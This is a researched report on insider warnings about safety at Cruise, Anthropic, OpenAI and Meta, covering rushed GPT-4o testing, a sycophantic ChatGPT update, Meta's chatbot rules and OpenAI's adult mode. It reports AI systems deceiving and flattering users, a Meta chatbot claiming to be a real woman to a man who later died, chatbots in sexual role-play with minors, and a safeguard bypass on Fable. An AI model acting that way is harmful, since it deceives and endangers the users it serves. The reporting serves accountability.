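On 2 October 2023 a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop, without telling them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also did not mention the dragging in a telephone call to the California Public Utilities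 Commission.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, which automatically suspended the commission's permission for paid driverless rides too. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The letter's concerns only partly matched this failure. The writer had warned about cars that stopped and could not move, whereas this car moved when it should have stayed still. The letter's published passages do not warn about pedestrians. The closest match is the claim that Cruise hid crash information from its own safety staff, because 17 months later the company withheld crash information from regulators. But different people were involved, and one does not prove the other.

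The warning about stranded cars was much more accurate. On 28 June 2022, less than four weeks after the first permit, several Cruise cars blocked an intersection until employees removed them. The commission could have tested this claim before the vote by asking Cruise for its vehicle retrieval records.

Even so, refusing the paid permits might not have prevented the crash. It happened downtown at about 9:30 p.m., outside the hours and area of the first paid permit, so Cruise needed the 2023 expansion to charge for rides there. But Cruise already had separate permission to offer free driverless rides throughout the city at any time, so the car could have been there anyway.

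The later penalties were all for withholding or misreporting information. Cruise paid the commission $112,500, the maximum, for withholding details of the crash for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). It agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and the Justice Department announced that it would pay another $500,000 over a false record. None of the penalties was for launching too early, which had been the writer's main complaint.

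### Who can stop an AI model in 2026?

No federal agency had an equivalent permit system for AI models when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The order required agencies to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable ones. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly barred the use of the section containing these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

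Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Amazon shared the findings with Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed them with US officials. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

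On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. They required Anthropic to get approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and the department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

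The two sides disagree about whether the warning justified the export controls. Officials said they used them as a last resort, after spending hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, then was given 90 minutes' notice to take the models down and no details of the threat.

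Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable had also produced code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the security executive Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the response was out of proportion. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

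The warning moved quickly because Jassy and the other callers could reach senior officials directly. An ordinary employee usually can't. The executive order sets out how developers and agencies should work together, but it names no office to receive reports from staff, and it covers only cyber capabilities. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so employees can't know whether it gives them a way to report concerns. They can still write to the Commerce Department, as anyone can, and California and the European Union have their own channels for reports.

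The same think tank argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based". An employee would struggle to show that a model fails a standard the government has not published.

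Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal regulator with the power to block a model's release. None has become law. Employees could send warnings to such a regulator, but it could repeat the Utilities Commission's mistake if it checked only whether the developer's paperwork was complete.

### What makes a warning useful

A useful warning gives a regulator a reason to use a power it already has. An employee who writes that an image generator is dangerous gives the FTC little to work with. If the employee can show that the company advertised the tool for children despite internal tests that found sexualized pictures, they have described a possible deception. The Cruise writer might have done better to write to the DMV, which could suspend a permit if it found the cars unsafe. The commission could have forwarded the letter, but neither agency has said that this happened.

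The regulator also needs evidence it can check without relying on the writer's word. Amazon's report described a technique that others could test, which helped officials see the problem and later helped Anthropic argue that it was minor. The Cruise writer described a safety concern that had been pending for six months. If the writer had included its date and reference number, the commission could have asked for that one record, which is much easier than investigating a company's whole culture.

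Two weeks was probably too little time to investigate Cruise properly, though it was enough to postpone a vote. An employee who warns a permit regulator early gives it more time to investigate. An early warning to the FTC may arrive before the company has made any claim to consumers, so the employee may have to write again after the launch, when the advertising is public and people are already using the product.

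## What did OpenAI staff report about the safety testing of GPT-4o?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. On 12 July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet that date. The article relied mainly on three people who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. They objected to how OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it, and did not describe any harmful output from it.

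### The week before the launch

Three sources told the Washington Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing procedure because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. Employees complained, but the testers had to fit the work into a week. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. One of the three sources said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

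In a second account, published in Fortune that October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that the testers had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to their source, safety teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. Google was about to present new AI features at a conference on 14 May, and the sources said OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from it by launching the day before. OpenAI denied this and said only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

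If this account is right, the internal channel did get the complaint to a senior executive quickly. She had granted such requests before, but she refused this one. Jones's first report, by contrast, went to a security team that could do nothing about an image model. OpenAI's new anonymous hotline could hardly have helped the GPT-4o testers, because the leadership had already heard their complaint.

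OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue the safety work.

A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more detailed defence, also anonymously. He said a week was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had expected this and held dry runs for several weeks. It also booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already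 tested.

He did not think his team had skimped on the tests, but he did not defend the schedule. He said the team was rethinking its whole approach and had concluded, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. The company's partial agreement makes the anonymous complaint considerably more credible, because both sides describe a week of rushed work and disagree mainly about whether it was enough.

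### What OpenAI's rules required

GPT-4o was the first big test of the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published five months earlier. Under these rules, the preparedness team rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team was to test each model with and without its safeguards, including versions trained to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every area with the safeguards in place.

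The Safety Advisory Group could only make a recommendation to the chief executive, as in the 2025 version. The framework also called for independent audits of the tests but left the timing to the advisory group, the leadership or the board.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no minimum time for testing and no deadline for giving the advisory group the results. OpenAI could therefore complete all the testing in a week without breaking its rules. A tester who thought a week was too short could argue only that it defeated the rules' purpose. The preparedness team member said the team had to warn the advisory group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. This is a serious weakness because the system's main check is a panel reading a report.

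OpenAI had foreseen, in general terms, the kind of pressure it faced during the GPT-4o launch. The framework called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture".

### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch and four weeks after the Post's article. Its main results for catastrophic risks were low:

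| Risk | What OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model solved 19% of hacking exercises at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | It scored 69% on an automated test of practical know-how and troubleshooting | Low |
| Persuasion by text | It beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons on political topics, but not overall | Borderline medium |
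| Persuasion by voice | Its audio clips and conversations shifted opinions less than human ones did | Low |
| Acting autonomously | It failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources | Low |

OpenAI wrote that it had run such tests throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". It did not say how long the sweep took. The week that staff complained about was therefore not the only testing GPT-4o received, which counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI did not mention in the card that the testers had asked for more time.

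More than 100 outside experts also red-teamed the model from early March to late June, finishing about six weeks after the launch. Much of their work concerned spoken conversation, and it was sensible to keep testing that after the launch because OpenAI initially released GPT-4o with text output only.

The timing of two other outside assessments is harder to defend. METR and Apollo Research, independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, did their work after the text version was public, too late to influence the decision to launch. METR gave the model 86 long tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo judged it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. Both findings support OpenAI's ratings.

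### What the evidence supports

There is little evidence that GPT-4o posed a catastrophic danger. None of the Post's three sources is reported to have said that it did, and employees had expected the model to pass the safety tests. GPT-4o was far from mastering the hacking and self-copying tasks, and METR's later work supported the same conclusion.

The main evidence on the other side concerns persuasion. According to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher told others inside OpenAI after the launch that the model might rate "high" in that area. OpenAI's framework barred the release of a model rated "high" until safeguards lowered the rating. The framework's first worked example is a model with a "high" persuasion rating, which the company holds back until safeguards and an outside audit are complete.

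OpenAI replied that the tests behind the higher rating had a methodological flaw and that "medium" was correct. The published results make this plausible. The framework defined "high" as the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", and a model that does no better overall than professional writers seems well short of that. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, but this is much weaker evidence because people usually don't notice or report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

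There is better evidence that the tests were inadequate, though the accounts conflict. The preparedness team member said his colleagues completed the tests. Fortune's source said the team had not entirely finished or verified them by the launch and had only a preliminary view that the model was safe. No one has publicly identified any test that OpenAI skipped. But the disagreement over persuasion shows that two rounds of testing could produce different ratings for the same model. With more time, the team could have investigated such a conflict before the public got access.

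The launch party is the most memorable evidence that OpenAI had assumed the result of the safety tests in advance, but it is less damning because OpenAI planned to release the older version if the new one failed. It would have had something to celebrate either way. The invitations show that leaders were confident of launching on time, but not that anyone was ready to ignore a bad result.

OpenAI's fallback plan was to release an older model on the same day if the tests produced an alarming result, which is good evidence of how firmly the leaders had fixed the date. The plan let testers reject a model without having to win an argument about delay. But it protected users only if the testers found the problem before the launch, and the finding on persuasion came afterwards. Staff had the authority to run the tests, and perhaps to trigger the switch to an older model, but not to take another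 week.

The Post's article also includes testimony from two former employees that is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote of the company as a whole that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before product releases, but he had resigned in February, before the disputed tests. Both statements suggest that the complaint about GPT-4o was not isolated, but they don't confirm what happened that week.

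### The questions from Congress

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July, ten days after the article, and asked him to answer 12 questions by 13 August. Several questions were about employees' freedom to raise concerns, since the press had also reported on OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. The senators also asked whether independent experts could test models before release, whether the government would be able to test the next one, and what problems OpenAI had found in models already in use. They cited the Post's article but did not ask how long the GPT-4o tests had taken, who had set the launch date, or who had refused to move it.

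Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". According to NDTV, Kwon repeated a promise to devote 20% of OpenAI's computing power to safety research over several years and said the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Altman added that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model. None of these commitments guaranteed testers a particular amount of time.

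Senator Chuck Grassley also cited the article in a letter, mainly as an example of what restrictive contracts might keep from regulators. Warren and Trahan came closest to addressing the testers' complaint in their letter of 8 August. They asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process after the warnings about GPT-4o, and requested a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked whether the Safety Institute would be able to delay a model's release, which matters more than early access if the company has already announced the date.

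The two legislators noted that OpenAI employees seemed to have raised their safety concerns publicly only after a product was released. In this case, that was partly because testers had little time. A tester who learned in early May that the launch date would not change had only days to find a reporter or a regulator, and would have spent those days working on the tests.

### Less time, not more

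In September 2024, after its promise of more time, OpenAI released a preview of its next major model, o1, which was designed to reason through problems step by step. Many teams under Murati thought it was not ready, a source told Kahn and colleagues, but the leadership overruled them. Altman reportedly wanted to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Staff who normally finish refining a model's answers before its release were still working on o1 weeks afterwards. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the launch, saying it had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards.

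In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The people involved also said that the testing was less thorough and had too few resources.

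The comparison may exaggerate the decline, because a company can automate tests that people once ran by hand, and experience with one model makes the next quicker to test. But automation mainly speeds up existing tests. It gives experts no extra time to look for unforeseen problems, and it doesn't explain why the testers themselves found the work less thorough. The new report also had more sources than the Post's story about one bad week, and it described a general practice.

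When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, published that month. This did not answer the complaint about time. An academic analysis, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), found that the document lets the chief executive decide who runs the tests, with what resources, and whether they take place at all. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Someone in that position would struggle to recognise a breach and so to report it.

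The new framework also removed persuasion, the only area in which GPT-4o had scored above low, from the risks that OpenAI systematically tests for. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to address the misuse of persuasion through the terms of service, since persuasion is hard to measure before release. The conflicting ratings of GPT-4o support the researcher's point about measurement. But without the category, testers who find a model worryingly persuasive no longer have a threshold to cite.

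### The update that flattered users

Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Users complained, and within days the company went back to an earlier version. This time OpenAI itself published the testers' doubts.

OpenAI said that in training it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Some staff had warned earlier against relying too heavily on user preferences, according to extracts from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept using the method because it had made GPT-4o popular, even though early versions that relied heavily on it had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

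Before the release, expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI had told them to look at tone and style but had not asked them to check for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well to it in a comparison with the old version.

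Those user trials were poor evidence against the testers, because people often like flattery and a model can win such a comparison by flattering them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for how models should behave have a section against sycophancy. But no one had turned that section into a test that the update could fail, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' judgment against favourable numbers.

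OpenAI then promised to address this directly by testing for sycophancy, formally considering behaviour problems in its safety reviews and letting such problems block a launch, FXStreet (2025) reported. The company had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but afterwards wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Microsoft might have learned the same lesson from its Bing trial in India.

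The power to block a launch over a model's behaviour helps staff because it gives an uneasy tester a recognised ground for objecting. It helps less with the 2024 complaint, because requiring a model to pass a test does not set how long testers may take, and they may need time to work out what "slightly off" means.

### What the leak can prove in court

Families of ChatGPT users have since cited the compressed testing in lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and crammed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. Seven more suits filed in California in November 2025 also allege that the company cut months of testing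 to a week.

These allegations go beyond what the anonymous sources told reporters. The Post described a week of tests but didn't say that OpenAI had planned months of them. Fortune's source named Murati as the person who refused the extra time. The families may be able to settle these points, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over schedules and messages and order executives to testify under oath.

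It will be harder to prove that the short testing schedule caused a death. In the hurried tests, OpenAI checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks and weapons, persuade people on a mass scale, or act autonomously. Another month of those tests would probably have revealed little about how ChatGPT responds to a distressed teenager over many weeks. OpenAI also changed the model repeatedly after May 2024, so users in 2025 were talking to a different version from the one in the disputed tests.

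A less famous passage in the system card may help the families more. Outside red-teamers covered self-harm, among other subjects, and in early testing OpenAI saw people use language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company called these instances apparently benign but wrote that it needed to investigate how such effects develop over longer periods. It had therefore identified emotional reliance as a possible risk by August 2024, and a court can ask what it did about that risk afterwards.

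Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their claim depends on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time. Internal warnings about harm to ordinary users, if the states can obtain any, would be much stronger evidence than rushed tests for weapons risks, which would be only indirect.

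## What did insiders disclose about romantic and sexual chatbots at Meta and OpenAI?

Through a lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, New Mexico obtained internal warnings about harm to ordinary users. Emails made public in January 2026 show that Meta's child safety staff objected to its romantic chatbots around the time of their release two years earlier. The press had already reported part of the story, including internal rules that the news agency Reuters revealed in August 2025. OpenAI had a similar dispute over an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which it announced in October 2025 and put on hold in March 2026 without releasing it.

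### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages. Employees and contractors who trained the company's chatbots used it to decide which replies were acceptable. Jeff Horwitz described the rules in two Reuters articles on 14 August 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both articles.

Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The examples of acceptable replies included one that admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old and one from a role-play in which the chatbot led a minor to a bed. The rules did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a further ban on describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. But a trainer who followed the rules would still have approved a scene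 that ended just before such a description.

Meta wrote that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said the rules marked the point at which Meta would step in and adjust the model. The passage on children therefore gave trainers no reason to correct a chatbot that flirted with a child, though it did not instruct chatbots to flirt. Meta offered the chatbots only to users aged 13 and over, so the eight-year-old in the example should not have had access. Planning for such a child was sensible because children lie about their age, but the obvious reply was a refusal.

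Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta declined to show Reuters the revised document.

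The document included several worked examples and explained why they were acceptable, which makes an oversight less likely, although people who sign off on 200 pages may not study every example. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. If an employee had complained that a chatbot was flirting with a child, a manager could have correctly answered that it was following the rules.

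Meta revised some of the rules that Reuters had asked about but kept those that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. Reuters' second article described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had declined after a stroke. He had exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Meta's rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. When a Reuters reporter tried Billie four months after his death, it was still suggesting dates.

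Nobody has publicly established that an employee leaked the rules. When Hendrix asked about the document's origin, Horwitz explained what it was for and who used it, but named no source. Contractors also used the document, so the source may have been one of them or someone further removed. But current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots did tell Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's wish to get people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

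### What Meta's safety staff had asked for

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* reported that staff in several departments believed Meta had crossed ethical lines in its rush to make its chatbots popular. The Journal heard this from people who had worked on the chatbots, then investigated the concerns over several months through hundreds of test conversations. In those tests, Meta AI, the company's main assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

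According to the Journal, Meta was cautious at first. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's proved much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also duller. Product managers told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe, and Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give minors access to sexual role-play and let adults engage in it with underage characters.

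Emails from the New Mexico case include some of these objections. According to DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that offering adults romantic companions with under-18 personas was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

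Meta said New Mexico had selected documents to give a false picture. Stone pointed to a February 2024 message in which an employee relayed Zuckerberg's views that companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers and that adults should not be able to use under-18 personas for romance. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed". These accounts are all second-hand, because the state's filing cited nothing that Zuckerberg himself had written.

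| What safety staff wanted | What happened inside Meta | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| No romantic companions with under-18 personas for adults | Zuckerberg reportedly agreed in February 2024 | The Journal still found them in April 2025; a court ordered Meta to prevent such use in New Mexico in August 2026 |
| Parental controls that could turn the chatbots off | An employee wrote in March 2024 that product leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision | Meta announced parental controls for AI chats in October 2025 |
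| No access for minors to chatbots capable of sexual role-play | In late 2024 Meta barred registered teen accounts from chatbots made by users, but not from Meta AI | Meta restricted Meta AI for teen accounts after the Journal's tests, and withdrew AI companions from teenagers in January 2026 |

Meta's best defence is that Zuckerberg had sided with the safety staff on under-18 personas, but that makes the Journal's findings harder to explain. Fourteen months later, adults could still have romantic role-play with chatbots that described themselves as high-school students. One user-made character that Meta had approved and recommended as "popular" presented itself as a 12-year-old boy. Either the decision never reached the people running the product, or they interpreted it very loosely. Zuckerberg's reported view on teenagers covered explicit conversations but not the "romantic or sensual"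 ones that the leaked rules permitted.

Unlike Shane Jones at Microsoft, Meta's safety staff could easily reach the people in charge. They held senior posts, and their proposals reached the chief executive. Their one clear success before the press became involved was the late-2024 limit on teen accounts, which they won after a long lobbying campaign that drew in more senior executives. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg had at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

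Meta called the Journal's tests manipulative and said they were so manufactured that the use they described was "hypothetical". Meta AI did often refuse or change the subject, and the reporters got round this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. But a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts, even if the user claimed to be 13.

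### From the leak to a court order

Politicians and regulators responded quickly to the Reuters articles. Senators including Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Particle's *Meta Admits AI Handbook Allowed Chatbots to Sexualize Children*. Later in August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that the companies would be held accountable for knowingly harming children. In September the FTC began its general study of companion chatbots by ordering seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested these products and limited the harm to young users.

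Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, wrote again. In the new letter, which his office published, he asked for the rules and an end to minors' access, with a reply due by 29 September 2025.

Meta tightened its rules for teenagers in stages. Fortune (2025) reported that in October Meta announced that teen accounts on Instagram would by default show only what might appear in a PG-13 film, and that teenagers would need a parent's permission to change this setting. Meta extended similar limits to AI chats. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

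New Mexico's case went to trial on 2 February. The state presented internal tests in which chatbots had failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. Such tests measure how well safeguards hold when someone challenges them, not how often ordinary teenagers received such replies.

In March the jury decided that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The case covered Meta's platforms generally, including its recommendation systems and what it told young users about the risks, so only part of that sum could relate to chatbots.

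On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people, and to change its products. Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. This second restriction goes further than what Sinha and Davis had wanted in January 2024.

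Biedscheid criticized Meta's position that people were misusing the chatbots. He said the company had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers got around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He considered such misuse "reasonably expected", which is a persuasive answer to Meta's earlier complaint about the Journal's tests.

The order may take a while to have any effect. Education Week (2026) reported that it applies only in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline for making the changes, and that Meta said it would appeal. Meta's obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

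The state had also asked for a court-appointed monitor who could investigate Meta's internal systems and receive confidential reports from employees, according to Fortune (2026). Biedscheid refused, finding the state's description of the monitor's work and standards too vague. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year. An employee who sees Meta breaking the order can still write to the attorney general, but the court has not created a separate channel for such reports.

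### The objections to ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan was public from the start. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow "erotica for verified adults" (O'Brien 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). He replied to critics of the decision that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company planned to launch the feature in December.

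Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the company's handling of the flattering GPT-4o update, objected in a New York Times essay in late October. In DT Next's reprint, *Moral hazard*, he describes leading OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021. The team discovered that a customer's text game running on OpenAI's technology was producing sexual fantasies that included children and violent abductions. Players started some of these scenes, and the AI started others.

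Adler had left OpenAI in 2024 and could not report on the safeguards it was preparing for adult mode. OpenAI's models had also changed enormously since the 2021 episode. But the episode gave readers a specific reason to doubt that an age check would be enough, because the model may introduce a child into a story even when the user is an adult and hasn't asked for one. Adler wanted OpenAI to publish evidence that it had dealt with the risks, in particular the mental health problems that Altman claimed it had reduced. He did not argue that it could never offer erotica.

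Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed the feature. She was concerned about users' well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in February, and The Currency carried its report.

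The timing of Beiermeister's dismissal makes retaliation a fair question but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may have dismissed her for the reason it gave, and even if it was wrong about the discrimination, it may not have acted because of her views on adult mode. Neither the complaint against her nor the messages in which executives discussed it are public. Her statement to the Journal dealt only with the allegation. The paper learned about the dismissal and her earlier objections from people it did not name, so she is included here as someone who objected internally. There is no evidence that she took the matter to the press.

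Her concern about children was well founded. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age-check system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that the company had 100 million underage users a week. If that error rate held for all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach".

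OpenAI missed its December date and then delayed the launch again in early March, saying it had more important work. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed this. According to Android Authority, the company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

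### How much did publicity change?

Reuters got Meta to delete the passages about children before publishing anything, and Meta itself says it removed them after the agency's questions. Several departments had approved the passages, and there is no sign that anyone was about to correct them. The Journal had a similar effect in April 2025, when Meta restricted sexual role-play for teen accounts after seeing the paper's findings. These are the clearest cases in which outside attention led to changes that staff had failed to secure.

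Disclosure changed the product less than it changed the document. In February 2025 the Journal sent Meta transcripts from a sexualized schoolgirl character, and users could still find the character two months later. Test users who said they were underage could often continue a sexual scene even after the April changes, because the new limits depended on the age registered to the account.

Meta may have withdrawn companions from teenagers in January 2026 for several reasons. It faced questions from the FTC, pressure from Congress and the states, and an imminent trial. The staff emails became public only after the withdrawal, though Meta's lawyers presumably knew what was in them. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, shortly before Meta released the companions, so the leak did not prompt that case. The state obtained the emails through its power to demand documents. For his finding on chatbots,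 the judge relied on testimony from an expert on online child exploitation.

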